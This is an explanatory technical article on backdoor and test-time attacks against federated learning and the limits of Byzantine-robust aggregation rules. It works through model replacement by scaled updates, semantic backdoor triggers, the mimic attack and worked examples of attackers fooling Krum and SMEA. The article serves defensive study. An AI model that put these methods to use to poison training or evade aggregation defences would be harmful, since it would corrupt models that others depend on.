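# Backdoor and test-time attacks on federated learning, and the limits of Byzantine-robust training

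## Federated learning and the points at which it can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into a global model and sends that model out for the next round. The clients can be millions of phones or a dozen hospitals. The name and the standard algorithm come from a Google paper, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). It was motivated by tasks such as next-word prediction on a phone keyboard, where the useful training text is everything the user types, including passwords.

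Federated learning keeps raw data on the device, so the server cannot check it. A client that lies about its data or its training still contributes to the global model. Much of the research on this problem concerns robust aggregation rules, which replace the server's average with something that a minority of clients cannot shift far, such as a median. These rules protect the training process, but the finished model can still go wrong in other ways. It may score well on every ordinary test and yet label any photograph with a certain sticker in the corner as a bird. It may also do worse than expected on new data, or fail when somebody slightly alters an input.

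### One round of federated averaging

At the start of a round the server picks a random subset $S$ of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters $w$, the long list of numbers that defines the model. Client $i$ starts from $w$ and runs ordinary gradient descent on its own $n_i$ examples, often making several passes over them, and ends up with parameters $w_i$. It returns $w_i$, or equivalently the difference $w_i - w$. The server then moves the global model by the weighted average of the differences. In the notation of Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*,

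$$w_{\text{next}} = w + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,(w_i - w), \qquad n_S = \sum_{i \in S} n_i .$$

A client with twice as much data gets twice the weight. The server draws a new subset and repeats.

Each device makes several passes over its data per round because communication is the bottleneck, and more work on the device means fewer rounds. It also matters that the devices start each round from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models, the result was a bad model if the two had started from different random weights, but had a lower loss than either one if they had started from the same weights.

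Honest clients normally send different updates, because one person's messages or photographs don't represent everyone's. Researchers call these differences heterogeneity. They help an attacker, because a server can't treat an unusual update as proof of malice if the model is supposed to learn from unusual users.

An attacker can easily exploit the weights, because $n_i$ is whatever the client reports. If nine clients hold 100 examples each and a tenth claims 8,100, the tenth gets nine tenths of the total weight. To prevent this, *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks and defences, gives every selected client the same weight, a variant taken from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018).

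### How one client can replace the model

Equal weights stop a client from exaggerating its data, but nothing in the formula limits the size of the difference $w_i - w$. Suppose the server selects ten clients with equal weight, and one of them has trained a model $X$ that it would like everyone to use. If it reports its update truthfully, the server moves about a tenth of the way from $w$ to $X$, and later rounds of honest training soon wash the change out. Suppose instead that it multiplies its update by ten and sends $10(X - w)$. Then

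$$w_{\text{next}} = w + \tfrac{1}{10}\Big[10(X - w) + \sum_{i=1}^{9}(w_i - w)\Big] = X + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(w_i - w).$$

The old model cancels out, leaving the attacker's model plus a tenth of the sum of the honest updates. Near the end of training, those updates are small or point in different directions, so the second term is close to zero.

In a system with ten clients, an attacker who wants to move a parameter from 2.00 to 3.00 can multiply its update of 1.00 by ten before the server averages the updates. If each of the nine honest clients would raise the parameter by 0.01, the new value is 3.009, compared with 2.109 without the multiplication. Early in training, when each honest client might still raise it by 0.5, the same multiplication gives 3.45, well above the attacker's target.

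Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced this attack as model replacement and tested it on image and text models. They write the general multiplier as $n/\eta$, where $n$ is the total number of participants and $\eta$ is a learning rate set by the server. The multiplier equals the number of selected clients when the server fully replaces the old model with the average of the new ones. If that average weights clients unequally, the multiplier becomes $n_S/n_i$. An attacker who knows none of these numbers can raise the multiplier a little each time it takes part and observe the effect on the global model. A multiplier that is too small still partly replaces the global model.

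The attacker needs $X$ to perform well on its ordinary task, because otherwise the operator would notice and roll $X$ back. So the attacker starts from $w$ and trains on a mixture of correctly labelled examples and examples of the behaviour it wants to plant.

An update ten times the usual length should be easy to spot, and a server can clip long updates or use a robust aggregation rule. Wang and colleagues therefore have their attacker keep its model within a small distance of $w$. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the combined update, so the server cannot inspect individual updates.

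### What a malicious client can do, and why

Researchers make very different assumptions about how much power the attacker has. The most powerful attacker they consider is the Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a client that may depart from the prescribed algorithm in any way, collude with other malicious clients, and read everything that passes between the honest clients and the server before it decides what to send.

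Data poisoning is narrower. In the same paper, a poisoning client runs the prescribed training faithfully, but on data that the attacker corrupted before training began. It cannot multiply its update by ten, and it cannot change course in reaction to what the others send. Its update is still a gradient of the real loss function, which restricts how strange it can be. (Other work is looser on timing: a client that takes part in many rounds could in practice swap in fresh poisoned data as it goes.)

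Model poisoning means altering the local training or the update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues let their attacker control the compromised client's data, training procedure and submitted weights, and change all of these from round to round. The attacker does not control the honest clients or the aggregation rule. Dao and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows nothing about the other clients or the aggregation rule. Attackers in experiments are therefore often weaker than the Byzantine clients assumed in theorems. A guarantee that holds against Byzantine clients also covers data poisoning, but a defence that stops one experimental attacker may fail against a better-informed one.

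The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that every data-poisoning attack is a special case of model poisoning, because corrupted data always changes the resulting update. Whether every model-poisoning attack can also be carried out by poisoning data was an open question at the time, and the survey only conjectures that model poisoning is provably stronger.

How often an attacker can act depends on the system. If a few thousand phones are selected per round from hundreds of millions, a compromised phone may take part once or never, while a compromised hospital in a consortium of ten may take part every time. Random selection also affects small simulations. For one of their main image tasks, Dao and colleagues use 100 clients, ten of them controlled by the attacker, and select ten per round, so about a third of rounds contain no malicious client.

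Attacks also differ in their aims. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to ruin the model's accuracy on all inputs or stop training from converging. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants particular wrong answers on a small set of inputs and correct answers on all others. The main example is a backdoor, which is behaviour planted during training that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The two aims call for different defences. According to the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, operators can usually detect untargeted attacks by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, which fall sharply. Such monitoring is less useful against a successful backdoor, which barely changes those measures.

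The word "Byzantine" describes what a client can do, whatever its aim. Some of the literature blurs this distinction. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, for instance, treats Byzantine attacks as the worst case of untargeted attacks. But a client that can send any update can also send one that plants a backdoor, so an aggregation rule's convergence guarantee does not by itself rule out backdoors.

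### When the attacker acts

An attacker can target a model during training or tamper with the inputs it receives after deployment. The table follows the division in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020).

| When the attacker acts | Typical attack | In training | At test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | Untargeted poisoning | Sends harmful updates, or trains on corrupted data | Does nothing; ordinary inputs go wrong |
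| Training and test time | Triggered backdoor | Teaches the model to link a trigger with a chosen output | Adds the trigger to an input |
| Test time only | Evasion | Does nothing | Alters an input until the model errs |

A trigger is the pattern or feature that activates a backdoor. The classic example is a small patch of pixels. The attacker adds the patch to some training images and relabels them "bird", then later adds it to any image they want the model to misclassify as a bird.

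In an evasion attack, the attacker searches for a small change to a normal input, often invisible to a person, that causes the model to make a mistake. The attacker doesn't need to plant a weakness in the model first. The strongest methods use the model's parameters to compute which changes to the input increase the loss, and keep the total change under a fixed limit. Federated learning makes this easier because the server sends those parameters to every client it selects, so an attacker with one compromised phone has at least an outdated copy of the model. Research on backdoors treats evasion as a separate subject. For example, *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoors that several clients plant together, excludes attacks that only perturb inputs at test time.

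The middle row of the table does not fit every backdoor. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. This is true of a pixel patch, but not of what Bagdasaryan and colleagues call semantic backdoors, where the trigger already occurs in the scene, such as a racing stripe on a car. The model misclassifies the photograph without anyone altering it. Wang and colleagues look for such inputs among those that are rare in the data. One of their backdoors makes an image classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In these attacks, the attacker acts only during training, and ordinary users may trigger the backdoor without knowing it exists.

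A pixel-pattern backdoor requires the attacker to edit the image at test time, and an attacker who can do that could often cause the same error by evasion, without first compromising a client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore call pixel-pattern backdoors strictly weaker than evasion. A semantic backdoor, unlike evasion, can cause an error without any change to the input at test time. Their example is a car's vision system that reads a certain roadside advertisement as a stop sign. An attacker relying on evasion would have to alter hundreds of billboards, while one backdoor would affect every car that runs the model.

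### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without a trigger, that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. Lian and colleagues count only inputs whose true class differs from the attacker's target. If $f$ is the model, $x \oplus g$ the input $x$ with trigger $g$ added, $y$ the true class and $y^*$ the target, then

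$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(x \oplus g) = y^* \,\big|\, y \neq y^*\big].$$

For example, an attacker might want a model to label any photograph containing a trigger as "bird". The test set has 10,000 photographs, 1,000 in each of ten classes. If the model labels 9,200 of the unaltered photographs correctly, its clean accuracy is 92 per cent. The evaluator then adds the trigger to the 9,000 photographs that do not show birds. If the model labels 8,550 of them "bird", the attack success rate is 95 per cent. Both scores can be high because the clean test set contains no triggers, so an operator who checks only clean accuracy would not detect the backdoor.

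Leaving out the real birds keeps correct classifications from being counted as attack successes. If the birds were included, an unpoisoned model that ignores the trigger and recognises 920 of the 1,000 birds would show a success rate of at least 9.2 per cent. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) excludes target-class inputs for the same reason, but some older figures include them.

An attack's success rate rises while malicious clients take part and usually falls once they stop, so a rate measured mid-attack shows little about how long the backdoor will last. Dao and colleagues report the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack and, separately, the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack stops during which the success rate stays above 50 per cent.

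### Three meanings of generalisation robustness

Papers in this field often call a model robust if it behaves correctly after training despite an attacker. Behaving correctly can mean three different things, depending on which inputs the model receives.

The inputs may be new clean data. The generalisation error is the gap $R(w) - \hat R(w)$, where $\hat R(w)$ is the model's average loss on the honest clients' training data and $R(w)$ is its expected loss on fresh data from the same sources. Boudou and colleagues separate it from the optimisation error, which is how far the training loss is above the lowest it could have reached, and observe that earlier theory on robust training dealt mainly with optimisation error. A model with equally high loss on training data and new data has a generalisation error of zero, so a small gap does not by itself make a model good. Clean accuracy on held-out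 data is related to the gap, but it measures only how well the model does on new inputs.

If the inputs carry a trigger, the relevant measure is the attack success rate. For inputs that an adversary perturbs at test time, the usual measure is the model's accuracy under the worst change to each input within a set limit, such as a maximum shift in any pixel.

Evidence about one of these is not enough to judge the others. The bird model above does well on new clean data and fails on triggered inputs. A normally trained model can do well on clean data, ignore a pixel patch, and still fail when an attacker perturbs its inputs. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* reports that such evasion attacks frequently reduce the accuracy of normally trained image classifiers to zero on standard benchmarks. Adversarial training, which feeds the model perturbed examples with their correct labels,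 helps against the kind of perturbation it uses but typically does little against other kinds. NIST notes that it also usually reduces accuracy on clean data somewhat.

A backdoor's measured success rate can also include the effect of a test-time evasion attack. Some attackers compute their trigger from the global model, so that it already resembles the target class. With one such attack, IBA, Dao and colleagues saw success rates of up to 60 per cent on small colour photographs before any malicious client had begun to poison the model, so the trigger was at that point working as an evasion attack. To measure what the poisoning added, an evaluator has to test the same trigger on an unpoisoned model.

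## What robust aggregation guarantees, and why triggers escape it

Model replacement works because one client can move an average by any amount. In the ten-client example above, nine updates are 0.01. If the server takes the median instead of the average, its parameter moves only from 2.00 to 2.01, and the attack fails. Robust aggregation rules extend this idea to updates with millions of coordinates.

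The theory usually simplifies the training round. Each client sends the gradient of its own loss at the current parameters $w$, instead of making several passes over its data. The server combines the $n$ vectors with a rule $F$ and takes one step. In this section, $f$ denotes the number of clients that may be malicious, not the model as before.

### How the rules combine updates

The coordinate-wise median sorts the $n$ values that clients sent for each parameter and keeps the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. The tutorial *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning* (Pinot and Gupta, 2023) illustrates both with five clients, one of them possibly malicious, that send (3, 6), (1, 2), (3, 4), (6, 3) and (8, 1). The first coordinates sort to 1, 3, 3, 6, 8, with a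 median of 3 and a trimmed mean of 4. Both methods give 3 for the second coordinate. The median update is therefore (3, 3) and the trimmed-mean update is (4, 3), neither of which any client sent.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For a single parameter, it is the ordinary median. The distances are not squared, so an update a thousand units away pulls on the point no harder than one a single unit away. There is no general formula for the geometric median, so the server approximates it by repeatedly correcting an estimate.

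Krum returns one of the submitted updates unchanged. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest total. The original version leaves the $f+1$ furthest updates out of each sum. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyses a variant that leaves out the $f$ furthest, and the examples below use that variant.

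*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) introduces smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). The server computes the covariance matrix of every possible group of $n-f$ updates and averages the group whose matrix has the smallest maximum eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is the group's variance along the direction in which its members differ most. With ten clients and $f=2$ there are 45 groups to check, but with 100 clients and $f=10$ there are about 17 trillion, so SMEA is mainly of theoretical interest.

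### Two attackers among ten clients

Suppose eight honest clients send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for some parameter. Their mean is 1.0. If two attackers each send 100, the mean of all ten values is 20.8. A trimmed mean with $f=2$ drops the two highest values, which are the attackers', and the two lowest, which are the honest 0.7 and 0.8. The remaining six values average 1.083.

Suppose the attackers instead send 1.3, the same as the highest honest client. The server again drops the two lowest values and two of the three 1.3s. The same six numbers remain, and the result is again 1.083, so sending an absurd value works no better or worse than sending 1.3. The rule limits the attackers' influence, but in both cases they still push the result 0.083 above the honest mean, because the server discards two low honest values along with two high ones.

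| Rule | Attackers send 100 | Attackers send 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20.8 | 1.06 |
| Median (also the geometric median) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.083 | 1.083 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| SMEA | 1.0 | 1.138 |

SMEA recovers the exact honest mean when the attackers are obvious, and does worst when they are not. In the second case, the eight values with the smallest variance are those from 0.9 upwards, so the server keeps both attackers and discards two honest clients. Boudou and colleagues use a larger version of this weakness in one of their proofs, where the honest clients split evenly between two opposite values. If at least a third of all clients are malicious, the attackers can make SMEA discard one of the two honest groups.

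### The (f, κ)-robustness condition

*Fixing by Mixing* introduced a common yardstick for these rules. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and every group $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the mean of the group. In words, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The condition covers every group of that size because the server doesn't know which group is the honest one.

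In the example, the honest variance is 0.035. For the trimmed mean, *Fixing by Mixing* proves the condition with

$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\Big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\Big),$$

which is 2.67 for ten clients and two attackers. The output therefore stays within $\sqrt{2.67\times 0.035}\approx 0.31$ of the honest mean, whatever the attackers send. The actual shift of 0.083 is well inside that. If the honest updates are identical, the variance is zero and the rule has to return exactly the honest value, which Pinot and Gupta compare to a majority vote.

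No rule can meet the condition once half the clients are malicious. Suppose five clients send 0, five send 1, and $f=5$. The five zeros have no variance, so the rule must return 0, but the five ones likewise require it to return 1. This contradiction does not arise when fewer than half the clients are malicious, but $\kappa$ must still be at least $f/(n-2f)$. With ten clients, this lower bound is $1/3$ for two attackers and $2$ for four.

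The trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this limit as long as $f/n$ is bounded away from 1/2. The median, the geometric median and Krum do not, because their $\kappa$ stays at a third or more even when only one client is malicious. For example, if four honest clients send −1, four send +1, and one attacker sends +1, the honest mean is 0 but all three rules return 1. *Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest neighbour mixing as a fix, in which the server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours before applying the rule. If the rule alone has coefficient $\kappa$, the combination has coefficient at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$.

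SMEA satisfies a stricter version of the condition, which Boudou and colleagues use. This version replaces the total variance on the right-hand side with the largest eigenvalue of the honest covariance matrix. The two versions are the same for a single parameter.

In federated learning, the limit $f$ applies to the clients selected in each round, and the server has to choose it in advance. The simulation described earlier has ten malicious clients among 100 and selects ten clients per round. With these numbers, about 6 per cent of rounds contain three or more attackers, too many for a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end. About one round in 1,500 contains five or more attackers, and no aggregation rule has a guarantee in those rounds.

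### From one round to the loss on honest data

A limit on the error in each round leads to a result about the whole of training. As before, $\hat R(w)$ is the average loss on the honest clients' training data. Suppose that at every $w$ the honest clients' gradients have variance at most $G^2$, so that $G$ measures heterogeneity. If the server runs gradient descent for $T$ rounds with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule and keeps the model from the round with the smallest combined update, then *Fixing by Mixing* proves that

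$$\|\nabla \hat R(\hat w)\|^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\hat R(w_0)-\hat R^*)}{T}.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the chosen model, $w_0$ the starting point, $\hat R^*$ the lowest possible honest loss, and $L$ an upper bound on how quickly the gradient changes. Longer training makes the second term vanish, but not the first.

This result covers neural networks, but it bounds only the gradient. A small gradient means that the honest loss is nearly flat around the model, which is true at poor minima as well as good ones. A loss is strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least some amount $\mu$ in every direction, and it then has a single lowest point. For such losses, *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows the stronger result that the honest loss ends up within $\kappa G^2/(2\mu)$ of its minimum.

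Both results concern an average over honest data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) acknowledge this limit. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* studies the trained model's overall accuracy and describes targeted backdoors as a challenging open problem.

### The error that heterogeneity leaves

When honest clients hold different data, no aggregation rule can drive the error to zero, because the server cannot distinguish an honest client with unusual data from an attacker. Suppose that at most two of ten clients are malicious. Two clients behave as if their loss were $\tfrac12(w-4)^2$, which is lowest at $w=4$, and the other eight as if theirs were $\tfrac12 w^2$, which is lowest at $w=0$. The two may be honest users with rare data, while two of the eight are attackers imitating ordinary users. The average loss of the honest clients is then lowest at $w=1$, since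 two of them are at 4 and six are at 0. Alternatively, the two may be the attackers, in which case the honest loss is lowest at $w=0$.

The server receives the same messages under both explanations, so it must output the same model. Its safest choice is $w=0.5$, where the honest loss is 0.125 above its minimum in either case. Any other choice is worse under one of the explanations, and further rounds of training provide no new information.

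*Robust Distributed Learning* proves a general version with the same kind of pair. The paper lets the variance of honest gradients be as large as $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla\hat R(w)\|^2$, so that clients may differ more when the model is far from its optimum. The extra term is needed because a fixed limit fails even for ordinary linear regression. Any algorithm must then, in the worst case, leave an excess loss of at least

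$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2 .$$

For the ten clients above, $\mu=1$, $B=0$ and $G^2=3$, so the formula gives exactly 0.125. A nonzero $B$ lowers the share of attackers that any algorithm can tolerate from $1/2$ to $1/(2+B^2)$, which is a quarter when $B^2=2$. In the same paper's experiment with handwritten digits, each client had images of a single digit. Training was tested with four rules, each combined with nearest neighbour mixing, and stopped converging under all four once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

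Heterogeneous client data can make robust rules less accurate even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 20 honest clients with different data, where some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy. Krum reached 89.9, the geometric median 82.6 and the coordinate-wise median 80.4, because these rules treated the clients with rare digits as outliers and learned mainly the two or three most common digits. They also devised an attack, called mimic, in which every malicious client copies the updates of one chosen honest client. Each malicious message matches an honest update, so the server has nothing to filter out, but the copied client's data count several times. With five attackers among 25 clients, Krum fell to 37 per cent and the coordinate-wise median to 64, while plain averaging stayed at 93.

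The exception is that a sufficiently large model may be able to fit every honest client's data at once, in which case all the honest gradients are zero at the same point and $G=0$. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that robust training then drives the honest gradient to zero if the share of attackers is small enough. But a model with that much capacity usually has many parameter settings that fit the honest data perfectly, and these can include a backdoored one.

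### Why a rare trigger escapes the bound

Take two models that give the same answer on every input without a trigger. One is clean. The other has a perfect backdoor and gives the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger is present. Suppose an input from the honest clients' data contains the trigger with probability $p$. The models can differ only on those inputs, so

$$|\text{error}(\text{backdoored}) - \text{error}(\text{clean})| \;\le\; p .$$

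If $p$ is one in a million, the honest error rates of the clean and backdoored models differ by at most one in a million, yet the attack success rate could be close to zero on the clean model and 100 per cent on the backdoored one. Suppose a theorem guarantees an honest error rate below 5 per cent and the clean model's rate is 4 per cent. The backdoored model's rate is then at most 4.0001 per cent, so it satisfies the guarantee too. Any bound looser than $p$ has this problem.

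The theorems above bound loss, and a confident mistake can add far more than 1 to the loss. The argument still holds with a larger bound. If the loss on any single input lies between 0 and 20, the two models' average losses differ by at most 20 millionths.

Testing on fresh honest data has the same problem. A set of 10,000 inputs has about a 1 per cent chance of containing even one with the trigger. For an artificial pixel pattern that never occurs in honest data, $p$ is zero and the two error rates are equal, so no bound on honest error, however tight, can separate the models. But if one honest input in fifty contained the trigger, the backdoor could lower the model's accuracy by up to two percentage points, and a tight bound might rule it out. Attackers therefore have a reason to choose rare triggers.

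Qiao, Bai and colleagues (2021) likewise argue in *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning* that a model that converges on the main task can still learn the backdoor as a side task.

### What the argument leaves open

The rare-trigger argument shows only that a bound on honest error can't rule out a backdoor. It assumes that some model differs from the clean one only on triggered inputs. An attack could still fail because no such model exists or because the attacker can't steer training towards it.

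With a strongly convex loss, a bound on honest loss can protect against triggers. If the honest loss is $\mu$-strongly convex and within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the parameters lie within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\mu}$ of the best ones. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, so its score on an input $x$ differs from the best model's score by at most $\|x\|\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\mu}$, whether or not $x$ contains a trigger. If the best model classifies a triggered input correctly by a wider margin than that, the attacker cannot change the classification.

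The protection is often weak, because the curvature tends to be smallest in the direction that the attacker needs. Suppose the trigger is a bright pixel in a corner that is always black (zero) in honest images. That pixel's weight has no effect on the honest clients' predictions, so only a regulariser, a small penalty on large weights, holds it near zero. If the penalty is 0.00005 times the squared weight, a weight of 10 adds 0.005 to the loss, which a guarantee that the loss is within 0.01 of its minimum would allow. A neural network's loss generally has no single lowest point, so even this kind of bound is missing for neural networks.

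The aggregation rule may still block the attack, even where the bound on loss does not rule it out. If the corner pixel's weight starts at zero, every honest client sends a zero update for it. The weight then stays at zero under the coordinate-wise median as long as most clients are honest, and under the trimmed mean with up to $f$ attackers.

Krum gives no such protection, because it measures distance over all parameters together. Suppose the model has a million parameters and the eight honest updates typically differ from their mean by 0.001 in each one, apart from the corner pixel's weight. The squared distance from an honest update to the mean is then about 1, and between two honest updates it averages about 2.3. Two attackers who can see the honest updates both send the honest mean with 1 added to the corner pixel's weight. Their updates are identical, and each is at a squared distance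 of about 2 from every honest update. The sum of squared distances to the eight nearest updates, counting the update itself, is about 12 for an attacker and 15 for a typical honest client. Krum selects the lowest total, so the server adopts the attackers' update whole. This shifts the corner pixel's weight from the honest mean by a thousand times the typical honest deviation in a parameter.

The coordinate-wise rules do better here because the trigger has its own weight. In a neural network, it usually shares weights with ordinary features. For example, a network recognises a sticker partly with the same weights it uses for ordinary edges and colours. Honest clients' updates to those weights differ, so attackers can hide malicious updates within that variation, as in the trimmed-mean example.

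### When limited influence per round is enough

Small pushes can add up over many rounds. In the trimmed-mean example, the attackers move the parameter by 0.083 per round. If they take part in every round and nothing opposes them, the total shift reaches 3 after 36 rounds and 8.3 after 100. If the backdoor needs a shift of 3 to start working, an attacker whose phone the server selects only once or twice will not reach that threshold.

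An attacker present in every round may also fail if honest training pulls the parameter back. If each round undoes 5 per cent of the displacement, the displacement levels off at $0.083/0.05\approx 1.7$, which is too small for the backdoor to work. If each round undoes only 1 per cent, it levels off at 8.3, which is enough. Boudou and colleagues find a similar division in their bounds for new clean data, where the attackers' contribution grows with the number of rounds for general convex losses but stays fixed for strongly convex ones.

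The pull against the backdoor can come from a regulariser, from ordinary features that need the same weights, or from honest examples that contain the trigger with its correct label. If the trigger appears once in a million inputs, honest data will almost never include such examples. A rare trigger therefore helps the attacker in two ways, because the backdoor barely affects the error rate on honest data and training on that data hardly removes it.

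To rule out a backdoor, a theorem about robust aggregation would have to bound the attackers' total effect over all rounds and how much that effect can change the model's output on a triggered input. The bound on that change would have to be smaller than the margin by which the clean model classifies the input correctly. The $(f,\kappa)$ condition bounds only the effect in a single round. Defenders rarely know the trigger. If they did, the server or the honest clients could add correctly labelled examples of it to the training data, and a bound on the honest loss would then cover triggered inputs directly.

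Another approach does without a single global model. In the simplest scheme that Qiao and colleagues describe, the server trains separate models on separate groups of clients and lets them vote. If $k$ clients are malicious, they can change at most $k$ votes, so they can't overturn a prediction that wins by at least $2k+1$ votes on any input, with or without a trigger. The drawback is that each model can train on at most $1/(2k+1)$ of the total data, which is a fifth if there are two attackers.

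## Theory of error on new, clean data when some clients are malicious

The convergence results above bound the loss on the honest clients' training data. Users give the model new data, so they care about the expected loss $R(w)$ on fresh, clean examples, also called the population risk.

### Two sources of error

Let $\hat w$ be the model that training returns, $R^*$ the lowest expected loss that any model can reach, and $\hat R^*$ the lowest possible loss on the honest training data. Then

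$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat w)-R^*\big]\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat w)-\hat R(\hat w)\big]}_{\text{generalisation error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(\hat w)-\hat R^*\big]}_{\text{optimisation error}} .$$

The left-hand side is the excess population risk. The inequality holds because the model that is best on new data is also a candidate for fitting the training data, so $\hat R^*$ is on average no higher than $R^*$. For example, suppose $R^*$ is 0.20 and $\hat R^*$ is 0.15, and training under attack produces a model with a training loss of 0.25 and an expected loss of 0.40 on new data. The optimisation error is 0.10 and the generalisation error is 0.15. The excess risk is 0.20, which is below their sum of 0.25.

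Most theorems on robust training bound only the optimisation error. The $(f,\kappa)$ condition keeps the server's step close to the average honest gradient, which is the gradient of $\hat R$, so training lowers $\hat R$ until heterogeneity prevents further progress. The proof is the same whether each honest client holds ten examples or ten million, so it can't show whether the model has learned a general pattern or the quirks of its training examples.

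### Uniform stability

One way to bound the generalisation error is to ask how much the trained model depends on any single example. Let $A(D)$ be the model that an algorithm $A$ returns when the honest clients' combined data are $D$, and let $\ell(w;z)$ be the loss of model $w$ on input $z$. The algorithm is $\beta$-uniformly stable if, for any two honest data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example,

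$$\sup_z\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(D);z)-\ell(A(D');z)\big]\le\beta .$$

The expectation is over any randomness in training. Only the honest data change between the two runs. The attackers follow the same strategy in both, although their actions under it may depend on what they see.

To see why $\beta$ bounds the generalisation error, take one training example in $D$ and replace it with a fresh example $z'$ from the same client, which gives $D'$. The model trained on $D$ has never seen $z'$, so its loss on $z'$ is, on average, a loss on new data. The model trained on $D'$ has seen $z'$, so its loss there is, on average, a training loss. Stability means that these two losses differ by at most $\beta$. Averaging over all the training examples gives

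$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(\hat w)-\hat R(\hat w)]\big|\le\beta .$$

Without attackers, $\beta$ is easy to work out for a convex loss. Suppose $n$ clients hold $m$ examples each and no example's gradient is longer than $C$. Replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most $2C/(nm)$, which moves the model by at most $2\gamma C/(nm)$ in a round with learning rate $\gamma$. If the loss is also smooth and $\gamma$ is small enough, an ordinary gradient step never pushes two models further apart, so these differences at most add up. After $T$ rounds the models are at most $2\gamma CT/(nm)$ apart, and their losses on any input differ by at most $2\gamma C^2T/(nm)$. With 15 clients and 1,000 examples each, $1/(nm)$ is 1/15,000.

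### What Byzantine clients add

Boudou and colleagues extend this calculation to training under attack. For a convex loss and any $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, they prove that training is uniformly stable with

$$\beta = 2\gamma C^2T\left(\sqrt{\kappa}+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\right).$$

The second term is the one from the attack-free case, computed for the $n-f$ honest clients. The first term comes from comparing the server's step in each run with the average of the honest gradients. These gradients have variance at most $C^2$ in any direction, so the robust rule's output is within $\sqrt\kappa\,C$ of their mean. The errors in the two runs can point in opposite directions, so they add at most $2\gamma\sqrt\kappa\,C$ to the distance between the models in each round. If the loss is $\mu$-strongly convex, every step also pulls the two models together, and $2C^2/\mu$ replaces the factor $2\gamma C^2T$,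 which grows with $T$.

The attackers' term does not depend on the number of examples $m$. The smallest possible $\kappa$ is $f/(n-2f)$, which equals 1 when five of 15 clients are malicious. With 1,000 examples per client, the other term is 1/10,000.

Boudou and colleagues show that this is more than a weakness of the proof, at least for SMEA (the rule that averages the $n-f$ updates with the smallest maximum variance) when a third or more of the clients are Byzantine. In a numerical example of their construction, five of 15 clients are Byzantine and the loss is $\ell(w;z)=zw$ with $z$ between −1 and 1, so the gradient is $z$ whatever the model. Five honest clients hold only examples equal to 1 and the other five only examples equal to −1, so the honest clients' gradients have mean 0 and variance 1.

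Each attacker sends 2. SMEA selects the ten updates with the smallest variance, which come from the five attackers and the five honest clients that sent 1. Their variance is 0.25. SMEA returns their mean, 1.5, although the honest mean is 0 and no honest client sent a value above 1.

If one of a client's 100 examples changes from 1 to 0, the client's gradient falls from 1 to 0.99. The attackers read the messages, notice the difference and each send an enormous number instead of 2. SMEA discards these numbers and averages the ten honest updates, which gives −0.001. The model trained on the original data moves by $-1.5\gamma$ per round and the model trained on the changed data moves by $+0.001\gamma$, so after $T$ rounds they are $1.501\gamma T$ apart, although their training data differ in one example out of 1,000.

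In general, for $n/3\le f<n/2$, this attack forces $\beta$ to be at least of order

$$\gamma C^2T\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}} .$$

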